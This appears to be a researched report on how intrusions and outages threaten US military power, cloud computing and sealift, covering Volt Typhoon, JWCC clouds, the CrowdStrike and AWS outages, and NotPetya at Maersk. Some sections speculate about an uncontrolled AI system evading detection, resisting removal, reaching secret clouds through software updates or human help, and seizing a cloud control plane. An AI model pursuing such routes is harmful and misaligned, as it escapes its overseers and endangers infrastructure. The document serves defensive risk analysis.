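The hackers did not act like ordinary spies. Once they had working passwords, they did little except explore the network and return occasionally for fresh ones, in one case over four years. From one victim they took diagrams and documentation for its control systems, relays and switchgear. These documents contain few secrets a foreign ministry would want, but they would be very useful to someone planning to turn the equipment off.

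The locations of the intrusions suggested a military purpose. According to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*, Brett Leatherman, the FBI's assistant director for cyber, said that the group had concentrated on infrastructure around the US Navy, particularly in island communities such as Guam. An attack there could affect the military without touching a base. Demarest (2024) notes in *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF’s Mahlock says* that disruption to food and water deliveries, health care or defence contractors could also hamper a military response.

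The evidence that the hackers were preparing sabotage is stronger than the evidence about whom they wanted to hurt. A substation near a naval base also supplies the town, so an intrusion there doesn't show which was the target. Investigators probably searched hardest around bases, which would make the hackers' interest in those places look stronger than it was. Not everyone accepts that the intrusions went beyond spying. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes a long-running espionage campaign, but also reports the assessment that the group was preparing to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan.

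China has denied responsibility since the first disclosure, as Task & Purpose reported at the time. Its officials may have been less categorical in private. According to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, they made "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" remarks at a meeting with American officials in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans took the remarks to mean that the intrusions were a response to US support for Taiwan, and concluded that China wanted to scare the United States out of joining a war over the island. Ambiguous remarks and one side's interpretation of them are not enough to support the headline's claim that China admitted to the attacks.

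Access to almost any city's water would be enough to frighten a government, but delaying its troops requires access to the right substation or port in the right week. A government also has to know about a threat to be frightened by it, so Volt Typhoon's great efforts to stay hidden fit a plan for sabotage better than a plan for intimidation. China may want to do both. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China keeps dormant access to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in war.

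### Did the campaign fail?

Kristina Walter, who directed the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told a New York conference in July 2025 that the hackers "really failed". She said they had wanted to remain unnoticed in American networks for a very long time, but investigators had found them and shown companies how to search for them. After the 2024 warning, infrastructure owners had reported that they had found the group and needed help. Leatherman agreed that publicity had forced the hackers to pull back and abandon some of their methods.

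Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, gave almost the opposite account in February 2026. He told reporters that Volt Typhoon was still embedding itself in American infrastructure, and that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Lee thought several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the hackers, but that many water utilities would never have the skill.

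Lee's company had some direct evidence. While helping American electric and water utilities respond to break-ins, Dragos (2026) found a separate group, which it calls SYLVANITE. SYLVANITE breaks in quickly and hands its access to VOLTZITE, Dragos's name for hackers whose activity overlaps with Volt Typhoon's. VOLTZITE had also entered the operations of American pipeline companies and studied what conditions would make industrial processes shut down, which brought it closer to causing an outage than stealing diagrams alone would have.

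Walter and Lee were partly talking about different things. The agencies may well have ruined many of the hackers' old hiding places while the group was making new ones. The FBI and its partners disrupted much of the group's network of hijacked devices in January 2024, but by September researchers saw the group moving traffic through compromised routers again, according to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024).

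Newer findings favour Lee. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes an investigation by Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecoms company Lumen, which found that Volt Typhoon had been connecting to its targets since late 2023 through short chains of hijacked devices. The group took these chains apart and replaced them every day, and could build a new one in less than two minutes. The researchers had notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors and organisations in water, energy and transport, and warned that this was not a complete count. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

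The hackers had therefore been using this system for well over a year when Walter said they had failed. Her statement is defensible if she meant only that they had not stayed hidden in the networks they entered first, but it looks premature as a judgment of the whole campaign. However, the hackers may not have been able to open the breakers of every notified victim, and nobody has published how many they could. Lee's claim about sites that will never be found cannot be checked, and he runs a company that sells help with finding them.

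### A plan without a result

The Volt Typhoon intrusions are good evidence that a capable planner considered utilities worth years of effort. If US officials are right about the motive, that planner also saw attacking utilities as a useful way to delay American forces. But Chinese intelligence may have overestimated how much a base would lose if its utilities failed, or the hackers may have collected access wherever it was easy to get and left the planning for later.

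Typhoon Mawar is better evidence of how a power loss affects military operations, because Andersen Air Force Base kept flying missions through a real blackout. An attacker could do more harm than the typhoon by timing a blackout for a critical moment, such as when submarines were loading missiles.

Other hacking groups have used their access to cause damage. Dragos attributes the 2015 and 2016 power cuts in Ukraine to two linked groups, and it reports that another group used access it had prepared earlier to destroy data on Israeli systems during the fighting of June 2025. These attacks make it more believable that Volt Typhoon could cause an outage if ordered to, but nobody has measured how much an outage would delay American forces.

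### What would carry over to an AI system

An AI system acting without human direction would face the same weak defences as human intruders. A stolen password would work for it too, and a poor barrier between office computers and circuit breakers would be no better at stopping it. Ferren and colleagues report that AI models can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, although the models can also help with the fixes.

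An AI system could be harder to detect than Volt Typhoon. Volt Typhoon had to steal its accounts, but a utility might give an AI system its own account, with permission to operate equipment. Staff looking for unusual behaviour would then need to know what was usual for that system, which could be difficult if it was new or its work changed every day.

An AI system could also be harder to remove than Volt Typhoon. CISA advises a company that finds Volt Typhoon to disconnect its office network from the internet and reset its passwords, while taking care not to interrupt critical functions. If an AI system is performing those functions, the company may be unable to remove it without interrupting them.

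An AI system would probably not choose the same targets as Volt Typhoon, whose interest in Guam makes sense because of Taiwan. A system with no stake in that dispute would have no particular reason to pick the utility beside a naval base, so the damage could be much wider than a state would want but less well aimed. It might single out the armed forces if it expected them to try to stop it, but a Chinese hacking campaign offers no evidence of how likely that is.

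A state has good reason to save its access for a crisis, when an outage would do the most harm. A faulty AI system would be more likely to fail on an ordinary day, when an outage would do a base less harm, but the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

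## How much military computing runs on commercial clouds?

No published figure gives the share of American military computing that runs on commercial clouds, but the amount is large and growing. Four companies hold the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and military customers had ordered more than $3.9 billion of services from them by the end of fiscal 2025. The work ranges from email to handling secret data for commanders.

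Cloud customers rent computers in a supplier's data centres instead of buying their own. A headquarters that loses access to its cloud may therefore own no machine that can run its programs, whereas a base that loses grid power still has its generators.

### What the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon's main commercial cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which it awarded in December 2022 to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four are hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing at global scale. They compete for orders from the military services and defence agencies, which can total up to $9 billion. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, manages the contract.

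The $3.9 billion figure comes from DISA officials, as reported by Perez in *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*. Orders had stood at $996 million in August 2024, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) quotes the contract's programme manager, Alee Long, as valuing more than 200 orders at just over $7 million. This later figure is clearly wrong, because it works out at about $35,000 per order and is a tiny fraction of the total DISA had already announced. "Million" may be a slip for "billion", but without a correction the $3.9 billion figure is safer.

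The Pentagon has committed much less money than the total value of its orders. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) cites contract data showing about $1 billion obligated by September 2026. The order total probably includes everything customers expect to buy over several years, while obligations cover only the money committed so far. AWS had 55 per cent of the obligated money and Microsoft 28 per cent.

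JWCC is only part of the spending. In May 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) announced in *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) a five-year agreement for Microsoft products worth about $9.7 billion, more than JWCC's whole ceiling. ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* lists a $581 million order for the Air Force's own programme, Cloud One, awarded to AWS without competition.

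Nobody appears to have a reliable total. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) found federal procurement records too imprecise to add up cloud spending. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told senators that under the successor to the JWCC cloud contract "we're going to know where all of the cloud compute is" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations*, 2026). Her remark implies that the department does not fully know now. Without that knowledge, officials would struggle to work out which missions a failed data centre had stopped.

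The successor contract will be larger, worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. It is open to American hyperscalers, and DISA asked for bids by 6 October 2026. The requirements include moving data between clouds and working with poor connections or none (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). In its *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025), DISA expected to award the contract between April and June 2027. A companion contract will bring in smaller suppliers, and MeriTalk reports that DISA hopes to invite bids for it in the first half of 2027.

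### What the armed forces run there

The Microsoft agreement covers office software and cloud subscriptions, so an outage could interrupt ordinary staff work. Other uses are closer to combat. *Transforming the Department of War's Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program* (Davies, 2026) describes combining information from across the forces into a common operating picture, a shared view of where friendly and enemy units are. Davies told Congress that the department's older data centres and networks could never have done this as quickly. If she is right, they would be a poor substitute in an emergency.

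The military still runs some of its own computing. DISA runs ten data centres in the United States and overseas and a private cloud called Stratus, which it is extending to commands abroad. These could keep some functions going if a commercial supplier failed, but DISA has not published how much extra work they could take on.

Allies buy from the same companies. In November 2025 Google announced an agreement to supply NATO with a cloud for the alliance's analysis and training centre in Poland. The system can run without a connection to the internet or to Google's public cloud, so an outage at Google should not stop it. NATO would still need replacement parts for the machines and software updates from Google. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for similar Google technology in September 2025.

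### How a secret cloud differs from a public one

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an impact level based on how sensitive the data they are allowed to hold is. It uses four levels (2, 4, 5 and 6), after merging levels 1 and 3 into the others. The scale does not cover top-secret services.

| Impact level | Data | Separation from ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-risk information | May share the supplier's commercial cloud |
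| 4 | Controlled but unclassified information, such as medical or export-controlled records | Software barriers and a military network gateway |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | Infrastructure reserved for government customers |
| 6 | Information up to secret | Dedicated infrastructure on the military's secret network |

A Pentagon official told MeriTalk (2025) that 50 per cent of the value of JWCC orders was for unclassified work, 30 per cent for classified and 10 per cent for top secret; the remaining 10 per cent was unexplained. Long said in 2026 that most of the contract's workload was at levels 5 and 6. These statements can both be true because level 5 data is sensitive but unclassified.

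At level 6, the machines are physically separate from those that serve commercial customers. They are in rooms approved for secret work, connect to the military's secret network and have no ordinary internet connection. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023) requires staff who support secret services to have a secret clearance and, unless the contract's cybersecurity plan provides otherwise, to be US citizens.

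These barriers would protect well against an AI system running out of control in a public cloud. It could not simply sign in to the secret region, and an overloaded public network would not slow the secret one. To cross the barrier, it would need help from a person, an authorised transfer of data or software, or a connection made by mistake.

### What the two clouds still share

The contract calls for "commercial parity", meaning that at every level of classification, military customers should get hardware, services and interfaces equivalent to those the supplier sells commercially. This gives the armed forces newer technology and spares suppliers from designing a second product. But a flaw in a supplier's standard software, or in a processor it uses everywhere, may then be in both the public and the secret cloud.

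Software updates are the main route into secret cloud regions. Engineers usually write and test the code on ordinary networks, then cleared staff inspect it and transfer it to the isolated region. An AI system that helped write an update could therefore cause a failure in the region without having access to it.

The transfer usually takes time, so commercial customers may find faults first. But they would miss a fault that appeared only on a certain date or under wartime conditions. The delay may also be short in an emergency, because suppliers must make urgent security changes within eight hours of a government request.

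The most important shared design may be the control plane, the software that starts, stops and authorizes everything else in a cloud. When an officer opens a file, the control plane has usually determined which machine holds it and whether that officer may read it. If the control plane denied every request, the files would be intact but nobody could open them. It could also redirect military work without stopping it. For example, it might connect a supply program to last week's stock list, and the program would keep ordering shipments of parts that had already left the warehouse.

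Each isolated region normally has its own control plane, so one bad command cannot stop them all. But if the regions run the same code, the same mistake could occur in each.

The Pentagon could not easily correct such a mistake itself, because JWCC requires suppliers to keep control of the hardware and underlying software, even in classified regions. JWCC also defines the management plane as the part of the cloud that users cannot access. Officials can order a change, send specialists to test the system's defences and dismiss a supplier that loses control of its equipment, but they depend on the supplier's staff to carry out repairs.

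Both kinds of cloud need power and cooling too. A data centre has batteries and generators, but in a long blackout it would need diesel from some of the same suppliers as the bases it serves. A headquarters with weeks of fuel could still lose access to its cloud programs if the data centre ran out first.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft's use of foreign engineers showed how a supplier can follow a staffing rule while weakening the protection the rule was meant to give. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The engineers could not work on the systems directly, so they gave instructions to American "digital escorts", who entered the commands.

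The escorts had security clearances, but many knew far less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. One told ProPublica that the escorts could not really tell whether a command was malicious. The arrangement covered sensitive unclassified data at levels 4 and 5. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers misused it.

Within days Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's clouds. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit. New Pentagon rules in September barred suppliers from using staff from adversary countries on its cloud systems. The rules still let other foreign engineers work under escort, but the escorts had to be technically qualified and suppliers had to log the engineers' work. Congress wrote a ban into law in December.

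The reforms deal mainly with who writes the commands. The same weakness could return if an AI system wrote them and the person approving them couldn't understand them. That person would have the authority to refuse commands but no good basis for deciding which ones to refuse. Detailed logs would help investigators afterwards but might not prevent the first harmful change.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

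On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st input when it was set up to receive only 20. The program read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimates, it had disabled about 8.5 million machines. Many could not restart properly to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delaying new versions of the program did not protect customers, because the faulty file was a threat update that went to everyone.

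Windows computers crashed in different companies' clouds as well as in ordinary offices, because the fault was in software that customers had installed on them. The outage disrupted airlines and hospitals, but little is publicly known about its effect on armed forces, and there is no public evidence that it stopped a military operation. A computer with no connection to CrowdStrike could not have received the update in the 78 minutes it was available, so an isolated network would have been protected.

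### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS had a different kind of failure on 20 October 2025 in northern Virginia, one of its main commercial regions. Two automated programs were maintaining the address records for a database service. One ran late and installed an old set of records over a newer set, and the other then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left the service with no address, so other programs could not find it even though the database machines still worked.

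Engineers restored the address by hand in less than three hours. But the software that started new virtual servers relied on the database and fell so far behind that it did not return to normal until about 14 hours after the outage began. Virtual servers that were already running mostly kept going. A military unit in that position could have continued its existing work but might not have been able to add computing power for an emergency.

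The failure reached services far from Virginia, including those of the British tax authority. There is no public evidence that it stopped AWS's secret regions or a military operation. The programs at fault were ordinary automation, unlike the AI tool that played a part in another AWS disruption. AWS could still override them, and it switched them off worldwide afterwards. This was therefore an accident and not a loss of control, but it shows that the effects of a small error in a control plane can continue after the error is fixed.

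### The strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. It advised customers in the Middle East to move their work to other regions.

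Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, each with its own power and network connections. If one zone fails, customers' programs should continue in the others. Two of the three zones in the UAE region went down. Many programs keep a copy of their data in each zone and accept a change only if at least two copies agree, which lets them survive the loss of one zone but not two. The separation between zones was enough to protect against a fire or a local power cut, but all three were within range of the same attacker.

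Iran's Fars news agency said the strike in Bahrain was meant to reveal how such data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The damage and the outage are confirmed, but neither AWS nor the Pentagon has publicly confirmed that American military work was running at the sites. Pentagon purchasing rules make this less likely, because they require suppliers to keep government data in the United States or its territories, or on military premises, unless an official gives written permission. Gulf forces or defence contractors may still have used the damaged AWS region.

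Three weeks later, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, DISA's director, told the senators that his staff were meeting daily to check which network equipment still worked and to find ways around failures. The open part of the hearing did not cover the attacks on AWS. It remains unknown whether the attacks affected American operations, and Iran's claim is not evidence that they did.

Before and during Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's government moved important data to commercial clouds elsewhere in Europe. When a Russian missile struck a government data centre early in the war, Ukraine had copies abroad. For a country under bombardment, a foreign commercial cloud may be safer than a military computer room.

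### Do several suppliers and edge devices remove the danger?

The Pentagon responds to such failures by buying from several suppliers and putting some computing close to the troops. In June 2026 the Neptune Cloud Management Office, which manages cloud services for the US Navy and Marine Corps, announced orders with all four JWCC companies. It said the benefits included better resilience and less dependence on any single point.

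As with backup generators, a second supplier helps most if the two fail for unrelated reasons. JWCC's standard for a highly available service is more than 99.9 per cent uptime, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. If two clouds each met only that minimum and failed independently, both would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year on average. A single fault that stopped both for an hour would make that overlap more than 100 times longer. CrowdStrike's update was such a fault for customers who ran it in both clouds.

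The calculation also holds only if each program is ready to run in both places, which buying from four companies does not ensure. The Navy office says its customers can choose the best service for each mission, which may leave each program with one supplier. Moving a program later can be difficult because every cloud has its own tools and ways of granting access. Eleven of the 24 federal agencies that GAO reviewed reported technical problems with using several suppliers, such as getting systems to work together.

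JWCC does not cover the work of moving programs between clouds, and a new order takes an average of 45 business days, or about nine weeks. Officials could act faster in a war, and the Navy already has orders with every supplier. But moving to a second cloud would still require a recent copy of the data, staff who knew that cloud, and enough spare machines there. If AWS failed, many customers would compete for those machines at the same time.

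Stanton told the senators that American forces were "never single threaded on any capability" when they entered a fight. His examples were mostly about communications, such as using a satellite when an undersea cable fails. A second communications route helps if the network is broken, but it can't restore a program whose only data centre has stopped.

Edge devices are more independent. These computers, some small enough to carry, run programs near the troops and can keep working without a connection to the main cloud. JWCC exempts disconnected devices from the rule that suppliers must keep control of their equipment. An AI system that had taken over a supplier's control plane could not send commands to an offline device, although it might have corrupted the software or data before the device disconnected.

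How long an edge device stays useful depends on its data as well as its battery. A terrain map might be good for months, but a list of spare parts would become less accurate with every delivery, and a picture of enemy positions could be dangerously out of date within an hour. The device also has far less computing power than a data centre, so its users would have to decide in advance which programs they needed most.

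DISA is rehearsing for such failures. Long said her team had taken part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis, to make the cloud more resilient. But these discussions can miss hidden faults like those that black start exercises revealed at bases. Officials could learn more by disconnecting a few important programs from their usual cloud for several days and seeing which kept working.

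## What happens to military transport when commercial carriers lose their computers?

In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya destroyed the data on tens of thousands of computers at Maersk, then the world's largest shipping company. Seventeen of its ports stopped working, but crews kept control of their ships and staff rebuilt the network in ten days. Maersk now manages 23 of the 60 cargo ships that the US government pays to keep available for war. Nobody has publicly shown that the attack delayed military cargo, but it is still the best evidence of how a computer failure at a carrier could affect an army on the move.

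### An armoured brigade's journey

US Transportation Command moves American forces around the world. Its head, General Randall Reed, told the Senate that more than 85 per cent of American combat power is based in the continental United States (*Statement of General Randall Reed*, 2026). To fight in Europe or Asia, an armoured brigade based there would have to move about 4,000 soldiers and more than 80 tanks across an ocean. The soldiers can fly, but each tank weighs more than 60 tonnes, and a C-17, the Air Force's main large transport aircraft, can carry only one. Ships therefore deliver 90 to 95 per cent of military cargo in wartime, according to Commander Jason Ileto, a US Navy supply officer writing for the Modern War Institute.

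Civilian companies are involved at every stage of the brigade's journey:

1. Base to port. Private railways haul the tanks to the coast. The military has special railcars for its heaviest vehicles, but the railways provide the track, locomotives and crews, and use software to decide which train runs where.
2. Loading. Drivers take the tanks up a ramp onto a roll-on/roll-off ship. Spare parts and other supplies mostly travel in containers, and the port's software records where each container is and which one a crane should lift next.
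3. Crossing. Civilian mariners sail the ship. They use software to navigate and to check that the load is stable.
4. Unloading. A foreign company or port authority usually runs the port of arrival, so American cybersecurity rules may not apply there.
5. Port to front. Local railways and hauliers carry the tanks and supplies inland, using their own software to assign vehicles and drivers.

A computer failure would affect some of this cargo more than the rest. If the port's software stopped, a soldier could still drive a tank up a ramp, but a crane operator might not know which of thousands of similar containers held the tank's spare parts.

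Wrong data can be more dangerous than no data. The Modern War Institute article describes how the *Golden Ray*, a vehicle carrier, capsized off Georgia in 2019 after an officer entered incorrect figures into its stability computer. The brigade's tanks would travel on ships of the same general type. In the same year the *Manukai*, an American container ship approaching Shanghai, lost its satellite navigation, and its display showed another vessel jumping from place to place. The crew looked outside and confirmed that the other vessel had never left port. That check works in a harbour in daylight but would help little in mid-ocean.

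### What carriers promise and what they receive

The Pentagon does not own enough ships and aircraft for a large war, so it rewards companies for promising the use of theirs. The Maritime Administration's *United States-Flag Privately-Owned Merchant Fleet Report* (2026) lists 188 large cargo ships sailing under the US flag in April 2026, and classes 170 of them as militarily useful. Many belong to at least one of the two main sealift programmes, and airlines have a similar scheme.

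| | Maritime Security Program | Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA) | Civil Reserve Air Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 ships | 101 ships, including those 60 | 253 aircraft, 29 airlines |
| Promise | Ships, terminals, logistics services and mariners | At least half of a company's US-flag capacity at the highest stage | Aircraft and crews within 24 to 72 hours |
| Reward | About $6.7 million per ship in fiscal 2027 | Priority for military cargo contracts, and agreed rates when used | Access to peacetime military charter work |
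| Activation | Through VISA | Three stages | Three stages |

The annual payment helps cover the extra cost of sailing under the US flag. The U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping* sets the amount through 2040, provided Congress supplies the money. The Maritime Administration's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2027* requests $400.5 million for the 60 ships and warns that their operators would probably move them to foreign flags without the payments.

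Joining VISA is voluntary, but a company that has joined must serve if the Pentagon activates the agreement, according to the Maritime Administration. Transportation Command first asks for volunteers. If too few come forward, its commander can activate the first stage with the defence secretary's approval, then the second and third if the need grows. At the third stage, the Maritime Administration allocates the ships, and operators must commit all the capacity of their dry-cargo ships in the Maritime Security Program. The government can also requisition ships if the agreement does not provide enough.

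These promises cover computers as well as ships. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024) lists information resources and systems for control and tracking among the services companies provide. Companies must supply the services needed to use an activated ship "at not less than the Participant's normal efficiency". A company whose network had failed might be unable to do that even if all its ships were ready to sail.

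The commander of Transportation Command activates the airline scheme in the same way. Its first stage is for small crises and disaster relief, its second for a major regional war and its third for national mobilisation. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* says that the airlines still operate their own aircraft and can refuse a mission they consider too risky. The Pentagon has activated the fleet only three times, for the 1991 Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the evacuation of Afghanistan, according to FLYING Magazine's *Pentagon Orders U.S. Airlines to Assist With Afghanistan Efforts*. For the Afghanistan evacuation, in August 2021, six airlines provided 18 aircraft. According to Janes' *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions*, they began flying the day after activation and carried evacuees onward from safer places without landing in Kabul.

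Delta, which belongs to the reserve fleet, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days after the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up. The aircraft could still fly, but if a similar failure happened during a mobilisation, Delta might struggle to provide crews within 72 hours.

### How much wartime transport depends on them

Reed told senators that VISA would provide nearly 20 per cent of the dry-cargo capacity for sending forces overseas, and more than 95 per cent of the sea capacity for supplying them with dry cargo. Most of the brigade's tanks would therefore probably cross on ships the government owns or charters, while its food, spare parts and much else would follow on commercial ships. The soldiers themselves would depend on commercial carriers from the start. Nextgov's *Transcom head warns of cyber risks to civilian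 infrastructure* (2018) reports that General Darren McDew, then head of Transportation Command, said commercial carriers provided 90 per cent of the capacity for taking troops to war.

Even the government's own ships depend on private companies. The Maritime Administration has signed 20 contracts, worth $6.2 billion, for companies to manage the 51 ships of the Ready Reserve Force, which the government keeps for emergencies. Civilian mariners crew the ships. A failure in a company's office systems would not necessarily stop a ship at sea, but it could make it harder to find a crew or order parts for a ship in port.

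The reserve fleet is also old. Fourteen ships retired during fiscal 2025 and 2026, and 11 more are due to retire between 2027 and 2031. Former Army supply ships have filled the gap for now. If the government does not replace those 11 in time, commercial carriers may also have to move more of the tanks.

### How NotPetya stopped Maersk

NotPetya reached Maersk through M.E.Doc, a program for filing Ukrainian taxes that Maersk had installed on a computer in Odesa. About 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used the program. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes how hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence broke into the small company that made M.E.Doc. They hid a backdoor in the program's updates, then used it to send NotPetya to customers.

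From there the software spread by itself, using two tools. One exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, though many companies had not installed the patch. The other took passwords from a computer's memory and used them to enter patched machines. Maersk's offices and ports shared a network with few internal barriers, so the infection spread around the world within minutes. The company's IT staff had warned about this weakness and planned a redesign, but nobody carried out the work, which did not count towards IT executives' pay.

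NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have helped because the damage was permanent. It paralysed 17 of the 76 ports that Maersk managed. Crane operators could not load or unload, lorries queued outside, and staff had to find temporary power for refrigerated containers before the food inside spoiled. Customers could not book new shipments. After several days, employees at the affected ports began keeping records on paper and taking orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

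Maersk staff needed about two hours to disconnect the company's global network. Up to 600 people at a time then worked on the recovery from a centre in Britain. They found backups of most servers, but not of the domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that controlled who could use which system. Maersk had designed these machines to restore one another and had not expected to lose them all at once.

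One survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office before the infection arrived. The local internet connection was too slow to send its data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain.

Maersk's ports came back within days, and booking resumed soon afterwards. Its terminals took more than a week to work more or less normally. The company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, but took nearly two months to recover completely. Jim Hagemann Snabe of Maersk said the company had lost only 20 per cent of its shipping volume during the outage and estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million. Some employees reportedly thought the true cost was higher.

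### Did the attack delay military cargo?

The attack affected Maersk Line Limited, the part of Maersk that serves the American military. It runs Maersk's US-flag ships, including those in the Maritime Security Program. Its president, William Woodhour, later told a union convention how the company had restored normal operations, according to the Maritime Trades Department's *MTD Speakers State Cyber Security Important to Future of Strong US-Flag Fleet*.

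There is no public record of a military shipment arriving late or going missing because of NotPetya. Some delay is plausible, because military supplies can share ships and ports with ordinary goods. But most of Maersk's ports kept working, and the Pentagon may have given its cargo to other carriers. The Modern War Institute article describes a delay to military equipment only as something a future attacker could cause.

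The current fleet list is a better guide to what the military might lose in a similar attack. Maersk's 23 ships include more than half of the container ships in the Maritime Security Program but only three of its 20 roll-on/roll-off ships. An attack on Maersk would therefore delay the brigade's supplies more than its tanks. American Roll-on Roll-off matters more for vehicles because it manages nine of the 20 roll-on/roll-off ships. It is much smaller than Maersk and might have fewer people to rebuild its network.

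### The Senate inquiry and what followed

Hackers had broken into the networks of the military's transport contractors years before NotPetya. In a 2014 inquiry report, the Senate Armed Services Committee identified at least 20 successful intrusions into contractors' networks in the 12 months from June 2012 and attributed them to China. Hackers had also broken into several systems aboard a commercial ship working for the military. In the cases the committee described, the hackers took documents, flight details and passwords but did not stop deliveries.

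Transportation Command knew about only two of the 20 intrusions. Other parts of the government knew about some of the rest but had not told the command. It could have planned a deployment that relied on a company without knowing that hackers were reading the company's files.

Congress responded by requiring contractors that are critical to military operations to report intrusions. Pentagon contracts now generally give companies 72 hours to report, and in November 2025 the department began phasing in cybersecurity certification as a condition of winning work. These rules should help the command learn about break-ins sooner, but only if the company notices the intruder, which many victims of Volt Typhoon failed to do.

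There is little public evidence on whether carriers have become harder to attack. In April 2018 McDew told the Senate Armed Services Committee that commercial carriers were too vulnerable to cyberattacks. He also described a war game in which American forces did not control the sea or air. He concluded that military transport was "distinctly vulnerable" because it relied on commercial partners, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War Game Shows TRANSCOM Vulnerabilities*. Reed's statement of March 2026 lists new tools for detecting intrusions and keeping cloud services running, but gives no figures on how often carriers are hacked.

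### China's civilian ferries

China would depend on civilian ships to invade Taiwan, because its navy has too few landing ships to carry a full invasion force. Since 2015 China has required builders of some new commercial ships to follow military standards. Large commercial car ferries have carried troops and armoured vehicles in exercises, and at least one has used a modified ramp to launch amphibious vehicles into the sea. In *More Chinese Ferry Tales* (2023), a report for the US Naval War College, J. Michael Dahm judged that in 2022 the civilian fleet probably still could not land forces and supplies on the scale that a major invasion would need.

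A ferry company's booking system would matter little in such an operation, because the army would take over whole ships and fill them itself. Port systems would matter more. Because the crossing is short and an invasion force has to arrive in a planned order, a one-day delay in loading could do more harm than it would to a supply ship bound from Texas to Germany. But a port system failure would also be easier to work around by hand, because soldiers can drive vehicles aboard and crews know the local waters.

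### Would another carrier recover as quickly?

Maersk's recovery is good evidence that a carrier can lose nearly all its computers and return to work within two weeks. Whether that is soon enough for an army depends on its stocks. Suppose a supply ship leaves every day on a 14-day crossing, and a computer failure prevents loading for ten days. Ships already at sea would keep arriving for two weeks, and then the troops would go ten days without a delivery. With a week's supplies in reserve, they would run short for the last three days.

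That delay would give planners two weeks to find another carrier. But the shortage would begin much sooner if the failure also stopped the port of arrival, which could happen if one company ran both ends of the route. The loaded ships would then wait offshore with no easy way to unload their containers.

Maersk had advantages that a carrier might lack in a war. The attack came in peacetime, and nobody struck again during the repairs. Staff could fly in from around the world, and telephones, Gmail and other companies' ports still worked. Maersk was also lucky that one domain controller survived. Without it, the company would have had no easy way to recover its logistical data, and nobody knows how much longer the work would have taken.

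Old-fashioned working methods also helped. Jones notes in *Cyber Threats to Commercial Maritime Order* that shipping workers still fill in some cargo documents by hand and send them by fax or on memory sticks. This is inefficient and gives hackers many places to get in, but it also means that some people know how to move cargo without a central system. After the attack, Maersk and IBM tried to build a shared data platform for the whole industry, but they abandoned it in 2022, partly because other companies did not want to share their data. A shared platform might have had better defences, but a single failure could have affected many carriers at once.

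The military is automating more of its transport management. Transportation Command is building a new system to manage transport and payments for more than 100,000 users, and hopes to finish it by fiscal 2030. Reed reported that his team had found ways to cut manual tasks by 95 per cent. This should save time and help commanders see where their cargo is. But it could also leave few people who have recently done the work by hand, as staff at Maersk's ports did to keep them running until their computers returned.

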